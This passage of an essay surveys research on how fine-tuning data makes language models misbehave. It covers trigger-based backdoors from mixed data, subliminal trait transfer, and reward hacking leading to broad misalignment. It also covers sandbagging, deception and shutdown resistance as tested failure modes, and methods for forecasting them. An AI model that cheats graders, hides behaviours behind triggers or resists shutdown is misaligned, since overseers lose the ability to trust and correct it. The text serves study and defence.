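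The effect was much weaker in models with public weights, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an unexpected way to strengthen it. The researchers put the name Michael in front of 600 requests with archaic answers. Two small models trained on these alone showed the old-fashioned persona in at most 10 per cent of replies to Michael. The researchers then added 20,000 requests from James or Alice, paired with bird names still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 72 per cent in one model and 77 per cent in the other, but stayed low for other names. The clean data had created a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

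Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In a small version, a model predicts a trait by adding two weighted inputs, one for the task (with a value of 3 when present) and one for the trigger (with a value of 1). In the poisoned examples, both are always present and the total should be 1. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the trigger alone gives only 0.1. If the training data also includes clean examples, which contain the task but not the trigger and should total 0, the task's weight must be 0 and the trigger's must be 1. The trigger alone then produces the whole trait.

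These results show that mixing benign data with bad data can be worse than using the bad data alone. Researchers had expected the benign data to weaken the effect of the bad data, or at worst leave it unchanged. Some critics, cited in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), consider fine-tuning on narrow data an unrealistic stand-in for full training and reasonably want experimenters to mix in benign data.

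### Traits that pass through numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any explicit references to the animal, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the lists. The student acquired the preference. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a later test on a model with 7 billion parameters. The original model chose the cat 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference, and 91.1 per cent for the student of a teacher that preferred cats.

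Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation that depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by a small change in parameters, Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes one training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

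Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. Copying the teacher on anything, even numbers, therefore tends to pull the student in the direction that gave the teacher its preference.

This suggested that the trait would not pass between models with different starting parameters, and Cloud's own experiments agreed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested that more thoroughly on small models with 160 million parameters. They varied the starting parameters and the order of the original training data, then counted the students with a stronger preference than any control student:

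| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the preference among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point makes the transfer much stronger, but it isn't necessary. In one run where both were different, the preference still rose by 61 points. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. In their smallest models, these lists still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect, although earlier studies of chat models had found that similar changes nearly eliminated it.

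The effect also varies between models, and no one has established why. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt.

Clarke and colleagues found that here too, diluting training data with clean examples can make a behaviour appear. They instructed a teacher model to answer in German, but it wrote only lists of numbers. A student trained on 5,000 of these lists, all for a user called Michael, never answered in German, so a test of those lists alone would have suggested they were harmless. When 100,000 clean lists for other users were added to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time.

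### Habits from ordinary training data

In all these experiments, researchers built the dataset to produce an odd result or to test whether it would. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for odd results in models that companies had trained normally. Developers assemble the data for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, in chunks that are each meant to teach one behaviour. The model can also learn accidental patterns from a chunk.

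Murray and colleagues found failures in every model they tested, using a tool that generates prompts, keeps the features that cause failures and searches again. For example, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. GPT-5.1 answered a vague question containing several "if" clauses by writing a program. Because the tool searches for prompts that cause failures, its success rate doesn't indicate how often ordinary users run into them.

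Companies rarely publish their training data, so the researchers looked for causes using Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It tended to write code when a question used formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in its training data, 85 per cent of them in a single coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane, and it had learned to reject true claims in the same format. The researchers trained new models with fewer of those examples, or with added examples of true claims about inventions. Both changes made the models reject fewer true claims, and the models still rejected over 90 per cent of false ones.

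This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behaviour changed with it. However, they worked backwards from failures they had already seen, and they examined only training on example replies. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good answers, can weaken or strengthen these habits. Murray and colleagues say that predicting by how much needs further study.

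### The persona account

The most influential explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model had already learned. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after training on bad data, picked the 1,000 most promising, and tested whether strengthening each one made the original model misbehave.

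The feature most effective at controlling misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Changes in the feature's activity also perfectly separated the aligned models in the study from the misaligned ones.

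One proposed explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. A bad character is likely to write insecure code, so strengthening it helps the model fit the fine-tuning data, but the same character also does many other bad things. This is another case of underdetermination, since "write insecure code" and "behave like a villain" both fit the examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises an argument that training favours the broader solution, "behave like a villain", because it is more stable and gives a lower loss.

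The toxic persona feature gave Wang and colleagues some advance warning of misalignment. It was already more active when only 5 per cent of a dataset was bad, although the model still scored zero on misalignment tests. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. But the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and they accept that an unknown kind would be harder to find. They also found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost completely removed the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. However, Dubiński's results show that a model can score close to zero after such a repair and still misbehave when given the right cue.

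Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. Models misbehaved more on prompts closer to that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they used a prompt to give a model an evil persona. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content cut misalignment by about half on average.

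Their results fit better with an effect that spreads out from the training data than with a complete change of character. But they computed the correlation on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and they report each model's best-performing layer, which they could identify only after seeing the results. Distance also ranks prompts without indicating whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a model could learn a bad character that appears mainly in contexts like the training data.

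### Giving permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from a more realistic source: reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating the grader instead of doing the task. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks like those used in Anthropic's real training became misaligned more broadly.

The researchers suspected that this happened because models associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. If so, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable should break the association. This remedy, called inoculation prompting, worked, although the model still learns to cheat. Anthropic has used it in training its own models. In a separate experiment that Schreiber and Goldstein cite, inoculation prompting cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

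*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) repeated the test and found that inoculated models scored about as well as models that never learned to cheat. It then tested the explanation more directly by training a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but still became misaligned when it learned to cheat. So inoculation works, but probably not simply by changing what the model believes about cheating.

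The protection is also incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the inoculation prompt can bring the misbehaviour back, even if they mean the opposite. The problem shrank but remained when they trained the model on its own outputs or included written reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic trains its models. Clarke and colleagues found that mixing in clean examples raised misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

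### Stopping training early

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results mostly from training for too long. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, separately on secure and insecure code. They scored completions of 240 neutral sentence openings and counted a model as affected only if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure one.

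GPT-4o showed the effect again. But only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs, which used different random seeds, and three more showed it in one run. The two models that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more affected, with a correlation of 0.67.

The researchers then tested saved copies from different points in training. In the seven runs with misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the insecure-coding task before the misalignment appeared. In five of the seven, stopping early avoided significant misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. OpenAI doesn't let customers save copies during training, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. That removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly 98 per cent of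 the task performance.

These results suggest that insecure code poses much less practical risk than it seemed to, especially for smaller models, but they don't carry over well to other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this while preserving 90 per cent of task performance. This may be partly because their test covers safety and harm, which the medical data directly concerns. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, so the apparent size threshold may apply only to insecure code.

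Companies rely more on large models than on small ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning on insecure code reduced alignment in all four large models it tested. Early stopping works only if developers test for the right behavior. Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently affected models, looked aligned when its training was stopped early but behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts.

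### Explaining a result and predicting the next one

An explanation that fits a known result may still fail on the next one. The mathematics of subliminal learning explained why copies of the same model pass on traits, but it also seemed to require that models share a starting point, which turned out to be wrong. In the educational control, a harmless reason for writing insecure code seemed to prevent misalignment, but misalignment appeared when Dubiński's team added a cue.

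Inoculation prompting did better, because the researchers stated a hypothesis, derived a remedy from it and tested the remedy. They made a real and useful prediction that misalignment would fall, but they did not forecast by how much or state the conditions under which the remedy would fail. Other researchers found those conditions by experiment. By the four tests, inoculation prompting is closer to the lead plugs in steam boilers than to the beam formula, although it has worked much better than the plugs did.

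Fine-tuned models show some regularities, even when their behavior surprises researchers. Separate laboratories get similar results from similar data, and changing 250 examples about inventors has a consistent effect. Researchers have begun to describe these regularities, but they learned of them only by running the experiments. What they have learned may or may not let them forecast the effect of a dataset nobody has tried.

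## Can misbehaviour be forecast from the training data?

In 2026 several research groups tried to forecast what a fine-tuning dataset would do to a model before training the model on it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt in *Alignment Forecasting*. They gave forecasters a model, a dataset and a kind of misbehaviour, and asked how likely fine-tuning was to make that misbehaviour more common. Their best method did much better than chance, but they say forecasts need to improve before developers can rely on them to choose training data.

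### Deciding what counts as misbehaviour

The researchers wrote more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception, resisting shutdown and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 replies in one field that share a subtle flaw. For example, one has medical answers with invented statistics, and another has half-finished coding help. An AI monitor checked that a safety reviewer would not flag these replies as unsafe. Six datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The other 16 are samples of two public training collections, most with a known share of flawed replies mixed in.

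The researchers tested what happened in each case by fine-tuning the model and asking it 200 multiple-choice questions on each failure mode, 20 times each. Every question has exactly one misaligned answer. In one question, a user wants to put their entire savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer calls this an excellent strategy.

They counted the misbehaviour as having emerged only if the change passed two checks:

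- The model chose misaligned answers more often than before, by more than chance would explain (p < 0.05, comparing the same questions before and after).
- The average rise exceeded μ + Kσ. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change when the same model trains on the six harmless datasets, and K is a multiplier chosen for each model so that at most about 5 per cent of harmless runs would pass.

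Suppose harmless training raises a model's sycophancy by 0.2 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is 0.8 points, so a rise from 3 to 5 per cent counts but a rise from 3 to 3.5 per cent doesn't. Without the second check, the smaller rise could count as misalignment, because 200 paired questions are enough to make it statistically significant.

### Four signals and a formula

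The researchers' forecaster starts by having an AI model read the data. The model samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any corrupting patterns. A second model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. The forecaster then combines four signals, all of them available before the fine-tuning:

- f, how often this failure mode emerged when the researchers fine-tuned other models on other data;
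- s, the dataset's score for this specific failure mode;
- w, the dataset's worst score on any failure mode, which matters because emergent misalignment spreads beyond the flaw in the data;
- m, how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability, p. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

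ln(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96f − 0.50s + 2.40w − 0.19m

A case that is average in every respect gets a probability of 12 per cent. If both of the dataset's scores are one standard deviation above average, the probability rises to 48 per cent. If the failure mode is also one standard deviation more common than average, it rises to 71 per cent.

Because w is the largest of the s scores, s and w almost always rise and fall together, and the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The minus sign in front of s is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safer if it pushes harder towards the failure in question. Leaving s out doesn't make the forecasts any worse.

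The researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and 20 datasets, then tested it on 426 cases that combined five stronger models with nine other datasets. Misbehaviour emerged in 95 of these cases, or 22 per cent.

### How well the forecasts did

The main measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

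| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading AI models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| Leading AI models, shown how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| The formula, using only f and m | 0.74 |
| The formula, using all four signals | 0.80 |

When the researchers gave the four signals to GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the formula, it ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for bad, 0 for harmless), was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the formula. Lower is better, so GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than a constant forecast of 22 per cent, which would have scored 0.173.

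Reading the data clearly helps. Within a single failure mode, f is the same for every dataset, so it can't show which dataset is dangerous, whereas the full formula ranks cases with an average AUROC of about 0.79. The formula is much worse at distinguishing between models. Three of the four signals don't depend on the model, and Chen and colleagues describe their forecaster as "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator".

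In the training cases, the choice of dataset explained 33 per cent of the variation in outcomes, the model 19 per cent and the failure mode 8 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, plus noise. A theory of generalization would have to explain that remainder, and the formula explains almost none of it.

The 426 cases also come from only nine datasets, six of which are versions of one public collection, UltraChat. The reported standard error of about 0.03 was calculated as if the cases were independent, so it is probably too small. When the researchers repeated the test with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold back, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

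### What a clearance is worth

A developer has to decide whether to use a dataset, so the forecaster needs a cut-off above which it raises an alarm. With a cut-off chosen on separate data, it was right 69.7 per cent of the time on a test set rebalanced to contain equal numbers of bad and harmless cases. Real cases aren't balanced like that. Suppose the forecaster catches 69.7 per cent of bad cases and clears 69.7 per cent of harmless ones, and that 22 per cent of cases are bad, as in the original test set. Out of 1,000 cases:

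| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 153 | 236 | 389 |
| Cleared | 67 | 544 | 611 |

About 11 per cent of the cleared cases (67 of 611) would still go wrong, and about 61 per cent of the alarms (236 of 389) would be false. If every dataset were used without checking, 22 per cent would go wrong, so the forecaster halves the risk in the cases it clears, but it also rejects many harmless ones.

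The equal split between the two kinds of error is an assumption. If the same average came from catching 90 per cent of bad cases and clearing 49 per cent of harmless ones, only about 5 per cent of cleared cases would turn out bad, but two-thirds of flagged cases would be harmless. A developer would also want to clear a dataset for all 16 failure modes. At least one mistake is then more likely than with a single failure mode, though not 16 times more likely, because datasets that cause one kind of misbehaviour usually cause several.

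False alarms do little harm if the developer can respond by training a small model and testing it. Forecasts that miss misbehaviour are more harmful, particularly if the developer tests less carefully after a favourable forecast.

### Using forecasts to clean data

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which examples to remove from a dataset. They started with 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed OpenAI's content filter and removed 244. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment increased less in models trained on the remaining 756 than in models trained on all 1,000, but most of the differences were tiny.

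Removing 244 conversations at random provides a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the full data raised its rate of misaligned answers by 2.1 percentage points on average. The rise was 0.9 points after forecast-based removal and 4.1 points after random removal. For GPT-4.1, random removal gave the smallest rise, at 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 after forecast-based removal and 1.3 with the full data. The researchers have no tested explanation for this difference between the models.

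The benefit was also unclear in open-ended conversation. Petri, an auditing tool, has one AI model talk to the model under test for up to 30 turns and another rate the transcript from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Training raised GPT-4.1's average score from 2.82 to 2.95 with the full data and to 2.91 with the filtered data. The difference between 2.95 and 2.91 is well within the margin of error.

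This may partly be because ordinary UltraChat data contains little to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of it with sycophantic business advice, removing data based on the forecasts cut the added misalignment by 26 per cent in one model and 59 per cent in another. But they measured this with multiple-choice questions too, and the forecaster had learned to predict answers to that kind of question. It is still unknown whether the forecaster can predict what a model does in conversation.

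### Injecting the data into an untrained model

A forecaster that reads the data will struggle if the harmful part isn't visible in the text, as with the lists of numbers that pass on a preference for cats. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such effects from inside the model, a task they call Data2Behavior.

Each layer of a language model turns a stretch of text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Wang and Xu's team run every training example through the untuned model, record the hidden state at the end of each example, and average them to get a summary of the dataset, h. They then ask the untuned model a test question, such as what its favourite animal is, and change its hidden state a at each layer to

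a + c × h

where c sets the strength. If the data has a hidden leaning towards pandas, adding h should make the model more likely to answer "panda". On Qwen3-14B this took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for actual fine-tuning.

The researchers built datasets that seemed unrelated to pandas, the UK, Ronald Reagan or New York City but were designed to create a preference for one of them. Keyword searches and GPT-4o detected nothing. The new method gave these results for Qwen3-14B:

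| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are good. The third has the right direction but badly underestimates the size of the change, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary control data also cut the preference for New York, to 0.8 per cent, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the fall, not the hidden bias. The method simulates only the bias in the data, so it cannot capture other effects of training.

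The choice of c is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the "best result". In the two safety tests where they list results for different values of c, the reported forecast is the highest of those at zero or more, even though a lower one was closer to the outcome. Always taking the highest forecast could never predict a fall, because setting c to zero gives the untuned model's rate. And if they chose c in some cases by looking at the outcome, those results aren't forecasts. Someone using the method on a new dataset would need a fixed rule for choosing c.

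The user also has to know which question to ask. Nothing in h indicates that a dataset is about pandas, so a developer who never asked about animals wouldn't find out.

### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Developers often train models on preference data, which pairs a preferred answer to each prompt with a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) search this data before training starts for the concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

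They begin with a formula for the ideal result of this kind of training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/k)

The reward, r, is a score for how good the answer is, and k sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model flatters the user in 20 per cent of its answers, and flattering answers get 0.2 more reward than plain ones. If k is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4, and the rate rises to 65 per cent.

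A predictive theory could use this formula only if someone knew the reward for every possible answer to every possible prompt, and preference data contains only examples. If the preferred answers tend to be both more accurate and more flattering, the model may learn to favour either quality or both. The data again underdetermines what the model learns, and the formula can't resolve this.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore look directly for what the model could learn from the data. Before training, they run both groups of answers through the model and use a sparse autoencoder to describe its internal activity as a set of concepts. They then use statistical tests to find the concepts that appear significantly more often in one group than in the other. Each is a hypothesis about what the model will learn, and a developer can decide which are unwanted.

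*Predictive Data Debugging* reports that predictions made from training data match what models learn with an R² of 0.9, meaning that they account for 90 per cent of the variation. An overall R² doesn't give the likely error for any one behaviour. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is advertising a product based on the method.

Its examples are still informative. The researchers examined Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request because the request was part of a story, while the rejected answer refused. Models trained on Dolci became more likely to comply with harmful requests. They also produced more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented.

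A general test of sycophancy showed little or no change after the training. But the analysis had picked out a group of examples that praised meaningless questions about physics, and the trained model did flatter users who asked them. Another group rewarded detailed stories about fish dying from the smell of people passing gas in a pond. Nobody would have written a test for that, so the method can find at least some problems developers haven't thought of.

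The researchers also planted problems to see whether they could remove them. They altered the answers to 5 per cent of prompts to include goblins, and the trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its replies, including in unrelated contexts. They tried four remedies:

- deleting the data that expresses the concept;
- adding a prompt during training that asks for the concept, as in inoculation prompting;
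- adding the concept to the model's internal activity during training, so that training has no reason to strengthen it;
- subtracting a score for the concept from the reward.

These greatly reduced the goblins, but Goodfire says they only partly fixed the invented links and the flattery about physics. Finding a problem before training is useful even when the remedy is incomplete, because the developer then knows what to test for.

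### Predicting one domain from another

Another approach gives up on forecasting before training and uses one measurement of the finished model to predict another. John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that if many image classifiers are plotted by their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images, the points often fall close to a straight line, once both accuracies are put on a suitable scale. They called this accuracy-on-the-line. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found similar lines for misbehaviour:

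Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in)

The in-domain rate, p_in, is how often the fine-tuned model misbehaves on the subject it trained on, such as medicine. The out-of-domain rate, p_out, is how often it misbehaves on another subject, such as home repairs. Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.28 and 10 per cent becomes −1.28.

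Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.5. If the model gives unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.14, which corresponds to unsafe advice on home repairs 56 per cent of the time. A medical rate of 50 per cent gives a home-repair rate of 31 per cent, and a medical rate of 10 per cent gives 13 per cent. These values of α and β are illustrative, since each pair of subjects has its own.

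The researchers fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, some on unsafe advice and some on sycophantic replies. They varied settings such as the learning rate, amount of data and length of training. For each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison, a single line fitted the results from all five models with an R² of at least 0.9.

Predicting new results is a stronger test than fitting known ones, so the researchers also fitted each line on four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe answers, R² was below zero, which means the predictions were worse than using the fifth model's own average. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both kinds of behaviour, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 60 per cent from one of 20 per cent, but not 5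 per cent from zero.

OLMo-3-7B was the main exception. After training on dangerous advice about extreme sports, its slope for unsafe medical answers was 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. A developer relying on the shared line would have expected far more medical misbehaviour than OLMo showed. That mistake would have been harmless, but the method doesn't rule out a model that misbehaves more than the line predicts.

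How answers are judged is another source of uncertainty. The AI judge, following the researchers' instructions, classed 25.4 per cent of more than 500,000 answers as unsafe. Under the stricter definition of misalignment from the original study of insecure code, the figure was 4.3 per cent. The points fell roughly on a line under either definition, but a forecast of "30 per cent unsafe" means little unless the reader knows which judge and definition were used.

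### Changing the slope

Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the line. For example, training for less time reduced misbehaviour on the new subject mainly because the model learned the original subject less well. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that stopping early did not separate the misbehaviour from the learning for reckless medical advice, although it usually did for insecure code.

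Choosing which layers to train had a larger effect. The slope for home repairs was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on unsafe medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. They also compared pairs of models that gave unsafe in-domain answers at about the same rate. When both did so at least half the time, training the last layers instead of the first reduced the rate of unsafe out-of-domain answers by a median of 28 percentage points. At lower in-domain rates there was often little difference.

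Models trained to be sycophantic on one subject became about as sycophantic on new ones, whichever layers the researchers trained. The researchers don't know why the two behaviours differ, or why depth matters for unsafe advice. When they added an "unsafe" direction to the model's internal activity instead of training the model, the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This counts against one possible explanation, that later layers have less access to the model's general representation of being unsafe.

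These lines are useful for designing a training run. A developer who has to teach a model something risky could train only the last layers and expect less of it to spread, even without knowing why. However, the lines can't forecast misbehaviour from the dataset alone, because the in-domain rate has to be measured on the trained model. Finding α and β also requires measuring misbehaviour on the new subject in other models, so the lines can't cover conditions that nobody has sampled.

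### The four methods against the four tests

| Method | Before training? | States its error? | Names its domain of validity? | Held up on new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: four signals | Yes | Yes, as probabilities that roughly matched the outcomes | Partly: 16 failure modes and datasets of 1,000 examples | Yes, on new models and data together, but only nine datasets |
| Wang and colleagues: injected averages | Yes, if the strength is fixed in advance | No | No | Mixed: two good forecasts, one far too low and one in the wrong direction |
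| Bhalla and colleagues: concepts in preference data | Yes | Only an overall fit | Loosely: training on preference pairs | Partly: planted behaviours and several found in public data |
| Mukherjee and colleagues: lines between subjects | No, it needs the in-domain rate | Yes, about 10 percentage points | Yes: one pair of subjects, with all layers trained | Usually, though less well for unsafe answers |

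The four-signal forecaster comes closest to passing all four tests. Its weakness is accuracy, which the tests don't cover. A forecast can be made before training, include an honest estimate of its error and hold up on new cases, but still be wrong too often to use. The accuracy needed depends on how the developer would use the forecast.

The result weakens the premise that developers can learn how a model behaves only by testing it after training. The method fits a curve to past cases, so it needs no theory of how networks generalize. But someone had to produce those cases by fine-tuning 12 models and observing which ones misbehaved, so the method can draw only on failures that people have already caused, noticed and survived.

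### Outside the tested range

Most of this evidence comes from fine-tuning on example replies, usually a few thousand at most. The preference study used a much larger dataset, Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs. Nobody has shown that these methods can forecast the effects of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so much of the training data doesn't exist until training is under way. A forecaster would have to predict what answers the model will produce, including ones that cheat the grader in ways nobody has thought of.

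The four-signal forecaster also can't predict rare behaviours, because it learned from tests of 4,000 answers for each failure mode. If fine-tuning makes a model do something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, the tests will probably contain no example of it, so the case will count as harmless. The tests will probably also miss misbehaviour that appears only after a cue, such as a user mentioning a fishing trip, unless one of the 200 questions includes that cue.

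The hardest extrapolation is to much stronger models. Chen and colleagues deliberately tested on five models stronger than those they had learned from, but all five were weaker than the leading AI models they used as forecasters. A company training the most capable model in the world would have to use a weaker model to read the training data, or ask the new model to forecast its own behaviour. The only test of self-forecasting so far used models well behind the leaders, and their forecasts were slightly worse than guessing.

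## Can testing after training take the place of a theory?

Testing can show that a failure is rare without explaining why, as long as there are enough tests and they resemble real use. The number of tests needed grows quickly with how reliable the system has to be.

### Counting clean tests

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If p were 3/n, this chance would be about e^(−3), or 5 per cent. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

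If the refund model handles 3,000 test requests without a wrongful refund, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million requests without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. Even that rate may be too high. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, and at one failure in a million, a billion queries would produce 1,000 failures.

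The rule also assumes that testers draw the trials from the conditions of use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. No number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the grader can't recognise.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Aircraft makers faced this problem when they began to use computers to operate flight controls. Regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

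In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. With one copy running, they would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and engineers could rarely afford more than ten.

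Engineers also hoped to save time by fixing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one repair and on 0.08 per cent after six. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but just finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years because the last bugs to be found are the rarest.

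Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by another route. They asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it runs for t₀ hours without failing. Their formula for the chance that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of lasting another 10 hours, a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer would need to watch it run without a failure for about a billion hours before expecting it to last another billion.

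A short test can justify high confidence only if engineers already have strong reason to believe the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if engineers need a typical life of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, they must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins. In other branches of engineering, they write, part of this confidence comes from a well-understood theory that predicts how a design will behave. Beam theory lets an engineer trust a new beam after one test load, or none. Structures also behave continuously, so a beam that holds 40 kN will hold 20 kN, whereas a program can pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

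A good track record is a weaker substitute for a theory. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and we know nothing else about the method, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe generations of a model, then, the sixth has a one in seven chance of failing. Littlewood and Strigini think even that estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and nobody has a way to measure how alike two programs are.

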